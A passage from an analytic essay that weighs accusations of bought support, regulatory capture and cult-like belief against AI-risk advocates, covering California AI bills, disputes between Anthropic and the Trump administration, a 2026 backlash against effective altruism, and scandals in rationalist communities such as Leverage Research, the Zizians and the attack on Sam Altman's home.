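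The essay contains three accusations that opponents of AI regulation have used ever since:

- Bought support: donors pay people to sound alarmed. If they also present the result as spontaneous public opinion, the campaign is astroturfing.
- Regulatory capture: companies encourage alarm in order to get rules that protect them from competitors.
- Cult: the believers are sincere, but they believe because their group does.

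Only the cult accusation resembles the contagion claim. The other two concern motives and could be true even if nobody caught the belief from anyone else. They also conflict with the cult accusation when a critic aims them at the same person, because a cult member believes the warning and a cynic doesn't. Trump's word "hoax" conflicts with the contagion claim for the same reason.

| Accusation | What the accused person privately believes | Evidence that would support it |
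|---|---|---|
| Bought support | Possibly nothing; the payment explains the words | Hidden payments for particular messages; people who fall silent when the money stops |
| Regulatory capture | Either; the company gains in both cases | A company that asks for rules which cost its rivals more than itself, even where they add little safety |
| Cult | That the danger is real | Members who keep the belief at great personal cost but lose it after they leave the group |

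A critic can avoid the conflict by applying the accusations to different people, such as cynical donors and sincere students. Andreessen did this, and said that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading panic is probably a bootlegger. But being paid doesn't show that someone is insincere, because donors also pay people who were already worried. The same test would make Andreessen a bootlegger for the other side, since his firm stands to gain if governments leave AI alone.

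### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the accusations became part of a fight over SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to keep the ability to shut these models down, and to write and follow safety plans to prevent mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and opponents pointed to the millions of dollars the center had received from Open Philanthropy. They also accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest because he had helped found Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against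 it, kept its AI investments. Because the center's sponsorship was public, this was ordinary lobbying by a funded group rather than astroturfing.

Opponents also said the bill would entrench the largest companies, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the big companies had been stirring up alarm to get a law like this one, most of them probably wouldn't have lobbied against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and ignored how risky their uses were. He didn't dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe.

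### Sacks and Anthropic

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, whose own venture capital firm invests in start-ups, also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting them.

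Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed an exemption in SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply to the claim that the law was meant to hurt start-ups. But the exemption doesn't rule out a subtler advantage. Anthropic already published the kind of policy the law requires, so it could comply with little extra work, while a large rival without one had more to do. To settle the matter, a critic would need a case in which safety and Anthropic's commercial interest conflicted.

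A better test came in autumn 2026, with the leak of a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to members of Congress. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, attacked it in detail in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. By his account, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Wiblin could not tell whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would be enough. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would undo most of the main AI laws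 in California, Illinois and New York.

In *AI #191*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, called the draft weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He thought Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse and that Amodei's later response was better.

The draft is evidence for a version of the capture accusation, since a company was writing lenient rules for itself. But Sacks had alleged nearly the opposite. He said that Anthropic was using fear to get strict state laws, and the draft would have replaced those laws with weak federal ones. Wiblin and Mowshowitz, who come from the communities that supposedly spread alarm on the industry's behalf, were among the people who objected to the draft.

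### State laws and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Many of the Republicans who voted against the ban wanted to protect children, musicians or the rights of their states, so the influence of donors who fear extinction can't explain the result. Supporters of a ban tried again in November.

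That month Sacks set out his theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg, he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of funded groups along with an opinion poll. In the poll, 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

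A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of the money, because China and the United States also differ in press freedom, economic growth and trust in government. The same survey found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where American donors had spent much less. Matthew Adelstein, the student blogger, added that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people would presumably fear what the donors paid others to warn about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

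The second attempt at a ban also failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept legislating. thezvi reports in *AI #170* that Sacks and others intervened in 2026 to stop another executive order on AI, while Illinois passed SB 315, which resembles the California and New York laws but also requires outside audits.

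### Subpoenas and a super PAC

In 2025, OpenAI took the accusation of bought support to court while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to become a more conventional company. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it and asked, among other things, whether Musk was funding them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home and that it also demanded his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was fair to ask about Encode's funding because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Encode said it had no money from Musk, as did Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project and was also subpoenaed. OpenAI had a large stake in the answer because these groups opposed its restructuring, and a subpoena is only a request for evidence, so it doesn't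 show who funded them.

Companies and investors who wanted less regulation were by then organising too. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its organisers said they faced a vast force that wanted to slow AI down. Their first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. AI companies and their leaders were now funding both campaigns, so industry funding alone no longer gave voters a reason to dismiss one and not the other.

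Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a New York Times report discussed by Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira's co-host, the writer Robert Wright, had complained in May that the industry's lobbyists were portraying Senator Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. That would make the alarm the work of a foreign government, which is hard to reconcile with the charges that it comes from a plot by American billionaires or a cult in Berkeley.

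### The campaign against effective altruism

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, the accusations came from senior levels of the American government. @DoWCTO, an X account linked to the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes what was probably a second post, on 16 September, declaring that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. According to Scribner, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

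These remarks condemned an ideology but offered no evidence about how anyone came to believe in it. The department also had its own dispute with Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, recounts that the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth's complaint about effective altruism was an objection to a supplier's terms and had little to do with extinction. He said, in remarks Forlini quotes, that people had used its "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

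Trump favoured the charge that support for AI warnings was bought. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces posts in which he said that the people warning about AI had also promoted the "HOAX" of climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that the public would soon learn whom they were working for, though he named nobody. A few weeks later he hosted the heads of the AI companies, including Amodei, who signed a joint commitment to police themselves. Wright interpreted this as Trump "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train".

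Sacks, by then an informal adviser, made a more specific case. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by amuse on X, lays it out with times and sums of money. The Wall Street Journal published its story about Coxon's resignation at 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before Coxon announced it. The first three people to share his post with a comment, all within 15 minutes, were professional advocates: Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth, who shared it after 27 minutes, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended more than $4.6 million in 2024 and 2025 for Encode, the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute. Tallinn had also led the 2021 investment in Anthropic that Moskovitz joined.

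The early newspaper story is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement. People who resign in protest often plan theirs, and newspapers often agree to hold a story until a set time. The first shares show that an existing network noticed the post quickly, as would be expected if its members follow one another as part of their jobs. Those shares can explain the post's first 15 minutes but hardly its 123 million views in a day. The grants show that some of the advocates shared a funder, but amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

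Sacks had a stronger point when he asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was not cutting corners, or at least "not yet". He had made a forecast rather than exposed a secret, so how much weight his warning deserves depends on how he arrived at it.

The charge most relevant to the contagion claim comes from Ben Goertzel, who leads the AI project SingularityNET, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel says he first took Coxon for a programmer frightened by his own work, but then concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organised community of worried people before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, what Coxon saw inside the companies may have strengthened his fear but didn't create it, and he is a less independent witness than his job titles suggest. Goertzel also alleges a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy",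 yet he grants that Coxon's doomerism "seems heartfelt". Both can be true, since a sincere person can also use a planned media strategy. But Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which would be strange if he were motivated by money.

### How the accusation spread, and the word "cult"

The attack on effective altruism also spread from person to person. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* gives the accusers' account. Right-wing commentators on X wondered whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced the money to nonprofits such as METR, others traced it further, and the label "effective altruism" appeared repeatedly. Within days, many people who had probably never heard of the movement were sure that it was dangerous. Probably some of them had read the grant records and others had trusted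 someone who said he had.

Critics with very different politics have called effective altruism a cult. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* describes a "secular cult" that puts utility above family, God and country, and says followers often discover it while studying science or engineering. Émile Torres, who has no sympathy for the Trump administration, calls it "a dangerous cult". In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres worries that Anthropic's stock-market flotation will give the movement billions of dollars. Torres asks readers for paid subscriptions, and The Dossier also has an audience to please, but neither has a financial interest in the outcome close to Andreessen's.

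Gyges (2026) goes furthest in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, concluding that "These people shouldn't make policy" and calling everyone else in AI safety, in effect, a smokescreen for the core group. This makes the accusation impossible to test. A worried researcher with no ties to Berkeley would ordinarily be evidence against the contagion claim, but Gyges would count that researcher as part of the smokescreen.

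Adelstein laughed at the charge and told Roytburg that he would like to see the cult that was "saving 50,000 lives a year". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 article inspired effective altruism, at first took the Department of War's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asks how an administration that created the Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness, and cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Charitable work doesn't rebut the accusation, since many cults have done it too. Singer's more relevant point is that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that intelligent machines might get rid of the people who made them, decades before there were rationalists or effective altruists to copy.

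thezvi, Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes these attacks as the main strategy for halting a preference cascade in favour of AI safety. On his account the attackers hope to produce negative polarisation, in which people reject an idea because they dislike those who hold it. He is a partisan in the dispute, but the posts about "Americanism" do fit that description, since they tell readers whose side to be on and nothing about AI. Anyone they persuaded would have become a skeptic through social influence.

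### Did the industry impose the story?

In a Prospect essay on the September warnings, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of machines that destroy humanity. He says the companies could draw on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that they dealt with politicians and journalists who had little practice questioning technologists. The myth of the companies' own genius also made their inventions seem terribly dangerous.

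Ball adds that the companies have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If executives have come to believe marketing that was meant to frighten people and make their companies look powerful, their public warnings are sincere. Ball's account then becomes a version of the contagion claim in which the worry starts in company offices rather than shared houses.

The order of events counts against his account. He mentions that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and OpenAI was founded the following year. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The story therefore spread from the writers to the companies, though the companies have since had far more power to spread it.

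Mowshowitz replies that AI companies discourage their staff from speaking about the danger, and that worried employees resign so that they can. If the industry wanted the public to be afraid, it would have no reason to keep its most frightened employees quiet. Some evidence supports him. Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, reported on a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees asked for a "right to warn" about AI and better protection for whistleblowers. In October 2026 thezvi noted that OpenAI had fired three safety employees.

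Other evidence points the other way. Hubinger gave his estimate while working at Anthropic, and he still works there. In July, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of slowing down. One commenter on the LessWrong post *safety researchers should take public stance* says they have been "repeatedly loud and explicit" that a race to superintelligence seems really bad. Another opposes a pause but thinks OpenAI and other companies need a culture in which employees feel free to discuss one. Companies may well tolerate general fears about the future but punish criticism of their own conduct. Wiblin thinks companies have good reason to be careful, because they are scared their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys.

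Resignations also give outsiders a skewed sample. A terrified employee may leave and write a post that 170 million people see, but a calm employee who has looked at the same systems has no reason to announce it.

### The case against the backlash

On 25 September 2026 Tyler Johnston, who had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, accused the people who had been alleging astroturfing of doing it themselves. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he collected more than 10,000 posts on X with keyword searches and AI tools, and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine were in use long before Coxon's post and rose sharply just after it.

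Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or other industry-backed political groups. He concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He acknowledged that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism. He also found people with no known ties to the industry who posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

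Johnston's evidence is of the same kind as Sacks's and has the same weaknesses. A sudden rise after a famous resignation would also be expected if people were simply reacting to the news. Johnston also looked specifically for accounts that promoted the backlash, so his sample can't show how common industry ties are among skeptics in general. Even if 40 of the 60 loudest accounts had such ties, thousands of quieter ones might have none. A tie to a company also doesn't show that the company told someone what to say. An investor has an interest in calling the fears silly but may sincerely believe it, just as a researcher with a grant from Tallinn may really be afraid.

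Johnston has interests of his own. He published the analysis at Model Republic, whose website links to the social media accounts of the Midas Project, the nonprofit he founded. He has raised money for that project on Manifund, a site that many AI safety donors use. He told a questioner there that the project had about $50,000 and might close or change course if it saw no clear impact. A finding that industry money is behind the backlash helps a group like his raise funds. He would be a bootlegger by Andreessen's rule, but it is fairer to call him an advocate whose figures someone else should check.

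A later investigation on the same site comes closer to showing that someone paid for a message. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, found more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" taken money over more than a year to promote articles favouring the AI industry. Some defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Nearly all the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and Andreessen. If the other payments were real, these posts were astroturfing in the strict sense, because readers took paid advertisements for the influencers' own opinions.

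The word "likely" is needed because one disclosed advertisement can't prove that the other influencers were paid. But the investigators put their data online, so the influencers and their critics can check it post by post.

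## Community scandals offered as evidence

Critics of the AI safety field can cite real scandals. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned, the software engineer Ian Duncan published a long history of them, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Duncan (2026) argues that the public can't judge Coxon's warning without knowing the community it comes from. He covers psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, a splinter sect linked to six deaths, and a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy. He also describes a ceremony in December 2025, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall to contemplate the possible end of humanity. Its organiser, Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%.

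Duncan's best point is that people from this community work at the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations, and that their friendships, marriages and feuds extend across organisations that now ask for the public's trust. This matters for a forecast like Coxon's, which rests on his own judgement, but much less for evidence that anyone can check.

Like a medical case report on one unusual patient, a scandal can prove that something happens and suggest how, but it can't show how often. A scandal is useful for assessing the contagion claim only if it shows how the people involved came to believe what they did about AI, and several of the most famous cases show nothing about that.

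### Fraud and sexual misconduct

In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy over billions of dollars that customers had deposited at FTX, and the following March a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He denied committing fraud and appealed. The social influence on his career is well documented. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill told him he could do a great deal of good by earning a fortune and giving it away. But that advice was about charity, and FTX's customers would have lost the same amount if he had cared only about malaria. Some of his grants paid for AI safety work, but the fraud can't explain why the recipients were worried about AI.

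The case is more informative about the idea that high stakes excuse anything. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, and keep taking it. After ten bets, the expected number of Earths is 22% higher, but the chance that any are left is about 1 in 840. Someone who reasons this way could justify a terrible risk to other people for a slightly better average result. It's uncertain whether this reasoning led to the fraud, because Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

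TIME reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several leading effective altruists about his conduct years before FTX collapsed. Some of those leaders later worked with him. A newcomer who saw respected people working with him could reasonably assume that someone had checked his character, which resembles an information cascade. FTX's bankruptcy showed that this trust in a businessman was misplaced, but no comparable event has tested the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

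In early 2023, TIME also reported seven women's accounts of sexual misconduct in effective altruism, ranging from harassment to assault. A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek reported similar allegations from eight women in the overlapping communities of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. These accounts are serious, but they describe how men treated women, not how anyone formed a view of AI. They bear on belief only indirectly, through who stays in the community, as with the Atlas student who later avoided it. When the same people can affect a woman's job, grant and housing, she may have to leave altogether if she complains.

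### Leverage Research and other closed groups

Some smaller groups provide better evidence about copying. The most detailed analysis by an insider is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan that the magazine Asterisk published in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, including exes and former clients. Those ties brought unusual candour but also make it harder for an outsider to know whom Brennan might have spared from criticism.

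Leverage Research was a Bay Area organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of lasting distress that she attributed to her time there. Brennan describes how the group's beliefs changed. Researchers began by charting how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They combined this with "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many later took the occult seriously, and even deciding who would pick up the groceries meant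 working around other people's beliefs about magic.

The way Leverage's researchers lived and worked made such ideas hard to check. They shared housing, dated one another, and got meals, transport and help with mental health crises from their employer. Research groups kept their work secret from each other, so sensible groups couldn't correct the strange ones. Other rationalists made things worse by disapproving of Leverage. Its members were uncomfortable having to defend their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them.

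Belief in demons is an odd error that recurred among people who lived and worked together, while few people in the wider community took it up. By the shared-error test, that is good evidence of copying within Leverage. But Leverage's isolation can't explain concern about AI, because Leverage's critics in the rationalist community shared that concern, as did people who had never heard of the organisation.

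Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, shows how a leader can manufacture agreement. Brennan calls its leader, Brent Dill, an "alleged rapist" and reports that members also described being coerced into taking drugs. If a follower objected to something Dill had done, he would ask several others about it. Even if three said he was wrong, he could send the fourth to talk to the objector, who would hear a sincere friend disagree without knowing that three others were on her side. If each of four followers had a 25% chance of siding with Dill when he was wrong, he could find at least one supporter 68% of the time.

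Dill also claimed authority over what counted as clear thinking. He taught that people nearly always have selfish motives and deceive themselves about them, and he picked apart outsiders' choices to show this. The teaching could let him dismiss any objection as self-deception without answering it. One former member considered it the worst harm that Black Lotus did.

### Secrecy and stakes at MIRI and CFAR

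The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is Yudkowsky's institute, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed alongside it to teach better thinking. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, compared the two to Leverage in a LessWrong post in October 2021. She wrote that she had a psychotic episode in 2017 and linked it partly to the atmosphere around the two organisations, including talk of terrible futures and heavy secrecy. Her account also bears on how people formed beliefs about AI, because she wrote that someone discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it closer.

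If Taylor is right, secrecy protected one of the main reasons for worry from criticism. Colleagues who couldn't see the argument for an early date would have had to trust the people who held it or work it out alone. Scott Alexander disputed her explanation in the comments and blamed a separate circle of friends for much of the trouble. Even if he is right about what caused the distress, the secrecy could still have harmed people's reasoning. Brennan judges that CFAR never approached the level of Leverage. CFAR tried most of its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

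Taylor told Brennan that rationalists distrust conventional experts and try to work things out for themselves, and that some reach poor conclusions. Others look for someone wiser to follow. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. Brennan adds that many effective altruists defer to more experienced members, and that the worst result is usually poorly considered views about charities. These remarks support the deference thesis better than the lurid stories because they describe an ordinary habit among people who were never in a cult. The remarks don't show how many people have the habit, or how many came to fear AI that way.

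Fear of AI also helped draw people into the closed groups. Brennan describes people who expect human extinction but lack the skills for technical research or policy work. They join any project that might help, and the unlucky ones end up somewhere abusive. Others spend hours on tense discussions of their own psychology because they think their procrastination could deprive humanity of its future. In these cases the worry came before the group, so the group can't have caused the worry, though it may have strengthened it.

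Benton House, the first rationalist group house, is a useful comparison. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he found the community, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program there, got a job, and now gives money to AI safety and global health. He believed in the stakes as strongly, and needed help as much, as anyone at Leverage. Brennan thinks that healthier groups kept in touch with outsiders and had practical goals, such as writing working software, where failure would be visible. One good house is weak evidence, but it suggests that extreme beliefs about AI don't by themselves make a group abusive.

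### The Zizians

The most violent case involves the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists nicknamed after a blogger known as Ziz. Brennan links the group to six violent deaths. The Ruffian, a newsletter, reports that one of the dead was a member who died in a gun battle with a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. The agent also died.

Prosecutors have charged Teresa Youngblut in the agent's January 2025 death, and she could face execution if convicted. A hearing on 28 September was the first in her case for more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). Her lawyers dispute the official version of the shooting, and in a July filing they questioned whether law enforcement officers had been accurate and forthright (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). One of her lawyers said he had waited 18 months for the government to share its evidence and had received little (Vermont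 Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026).

In California, prosecutors accused Maximilian Snyder of murdering Curtis Lind, the group's former landlord, who had survived a sword attack and was the main witness in an earlier case against several members. Brennan believes the violence followed from an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) under which members should always escalate when threatened. Brennan also calls any account of the group speculative, because there are no former members to interview.

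If that account is right, shared housing matters less here than at Leverage. Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, and The Ruffian says they never met. His conduct would look the same whether a bad argument persuaded him or he trusted an author he had never met. Either way, the idea Brennan blames is about threats, and many people accept the arguments about AI without accepting Ziz's decision theory. The Ruffian says most rationalists are appalled by the group. The Zizians had also turned against the community's institutions before any of the deaths. In 2019, police arrested four members at a protest against MIRI and CFAR outside a CFAR retreat.

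Still, the stakes seem to have played a part. One person familiar with the group told Brennan that its members saw themselves as part of a story in which every action had great meaning. Small matters came to feel as weighty as grave ones, so a gunfight with the police could seem no stranger than an argument about the dishes.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, of the attack and of then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds an allegation that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. His writings warned of "impending extinction",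 according to court filings.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and carry between 19 years and life in prison. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes his public defender, who attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. The Department of Justice (2026) says that the explosives charge alone carries at least five years, and that he is presumed innocent unless convicted. In July the defence said that he had been in acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police were also investigating whether he had help, and *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) says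 they wanted to identify a young woman who had asked his hotel for a late checkout.

Moreno-Gama had belonged for about two years to the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous". His membership is weak evidence that people catch the worry from others, since he met worried people on the server but may have joined because he was already afraid. He lived in Texas, studied at a community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria, far from the shared houses that critics describe. Courthouse News reports that his defence told the court he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. If he was psychotic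 in April, his state of mind then is poor evidence of how other people reason about AI.

Critics also blamed the movement's language. In 2023 Yudkowsky had written in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Days after the attack, Shapira, a PauseAI member, debated this with Steven Balik, an investor who considered any talk of airstrikes incendiary. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky had described states enforcing a treaty, as they might any other, and had not invited anyone to act alone. He also said that when the suspect hinted in the Discord server at taking matters into his own hands, other members told him firmly that this wasn't what they did. The dispute is about how a warning might lead to violence, which a true warning could do as easily as a false one.

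### The missing base rate

Duncan's list of cases would be stronger evidence if anyone knew how many to expect. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and some of those groups did no harm. Six out of 60 small groups would be alarming, while six out of 2,000 might be better than average for young people who share houses in an expensive city. Nobody has counted the groups, or produced a matching figure for start-ups, churches, political sects or meditation centres. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", and a murder with an unusual philosophical justification does get more attention than an ordinary one.

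Publicity can make the less abusive of two communities look worse. Imagine two communities with 1,000 small groups each. In the first, 20 groups turn abusive and 18 become publicly known, because members write long essays about what went wrong. In the second, 40 turn abusive but only 12 become known. A reader of the news would think the first community was worse, although it has half as many abusive groups. Rationalists do publish unusually long accounts of their own failures, which may inflate their number of known scandals. But closed groups with secrecy rules could also be hiding cases, so the bias might run the other way.

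The second missing figure is the share of worried researchers who had any tie to these groups, which depends on what counts as a tie. If reading LessWrong counts, a large part of the AI safety field has one, but very few people in the field lived at Leverage or followed Ziz. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career at universities and Google, never belonged to any of these groups. If, for example, 50 of 2,000 worried researchers had lived in such a group, setting aside their opinions would leave 1,950. A critic would also need the figure for researchers who aren't worried, because if 2.5% of them had lived in one too, membership would be unrelated to worry.

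The same reasoning applies to the firebombing. If the Politico poll is right, roughly 170 million American adults see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One accused attacker among so many people is a reason to protect Altman, but it is almost no evidence about the rest of them.

### Admissions and reforms

The communities have admitted to some of these failures. CFAR published an account of its mistakes in dealing with Dill. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, publicly expressed sympathy for former members after Curzi's essay, although the original organisation had broken up in 2019. A trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, resigned after acknowledging that he was one of the men in TIME's article. The charity also agreed to repay the FTX estate about $27 million. It has been separating its projects into independent organisations,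 which should make it harder for one scandal or one set of trustees to affect them all.

After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the violence. Some people had already warned against using high stakes to excuse harm. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky published an essay on the dangers of trying to maximise good regardless of the harm. The essay weakens the charge that the movement's leaders all endorsed such reasoning, but a warning from a respected leader was not enough to prevent the FTX scandal.

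Brennan makes more practical recommendations, such as keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having friends who aren't rationalists. Brennan also wants the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people who can't get one as if their lives were pointless. Another recommendation is to distrust long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially those that conclude that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Pinker criticizes the case for AI catastrophe on much the same grounds.

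Brennan also advises people not to accept something just because everyone around them believes it. They should first check the argument themselves, or ask someone who is outside their circle of friends and wasn't introduced by anyone in it. Such a person might be hard to find in Berkeley.

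## First-person accounts of deferring and of changing one's mind

Brennan advises checking an argument before believing it. Several other insiders suspect that many people in these communities don't do this, and have described how they think deference works. But other people, including two of the most respected scientists in AI, say that evidence changed their minds.

### Insiders who suspect deference

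In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that the best anyone could hope for was to "die with dignity". That June Ben Garfinkel, who researched AI governance at Oxford, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He thought a fair number of people were "more freaked out than they need to be", and suspected they were deferring to Yudkowsky or to others who had deferred to him. He worried most about newcomers, who tend to trust well-known figures and may not realise how much people in the field disagree. But he mentioned only "some anecdotes" of this and didn't describe any.

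Garfinkel later offered a better reason to think people were deferring. Yudkowsky's post had caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having that effect under another name. If people became more worried because Yudkowsky despaired, without learning any new reasons to, they were deferring to him. However, Garfinkel saw only that people reacted, and did not measure anyone's estimate of the risk before and after. Some readers may have been upset by the post's tone, or may have argued about it without changing their view of the danger.

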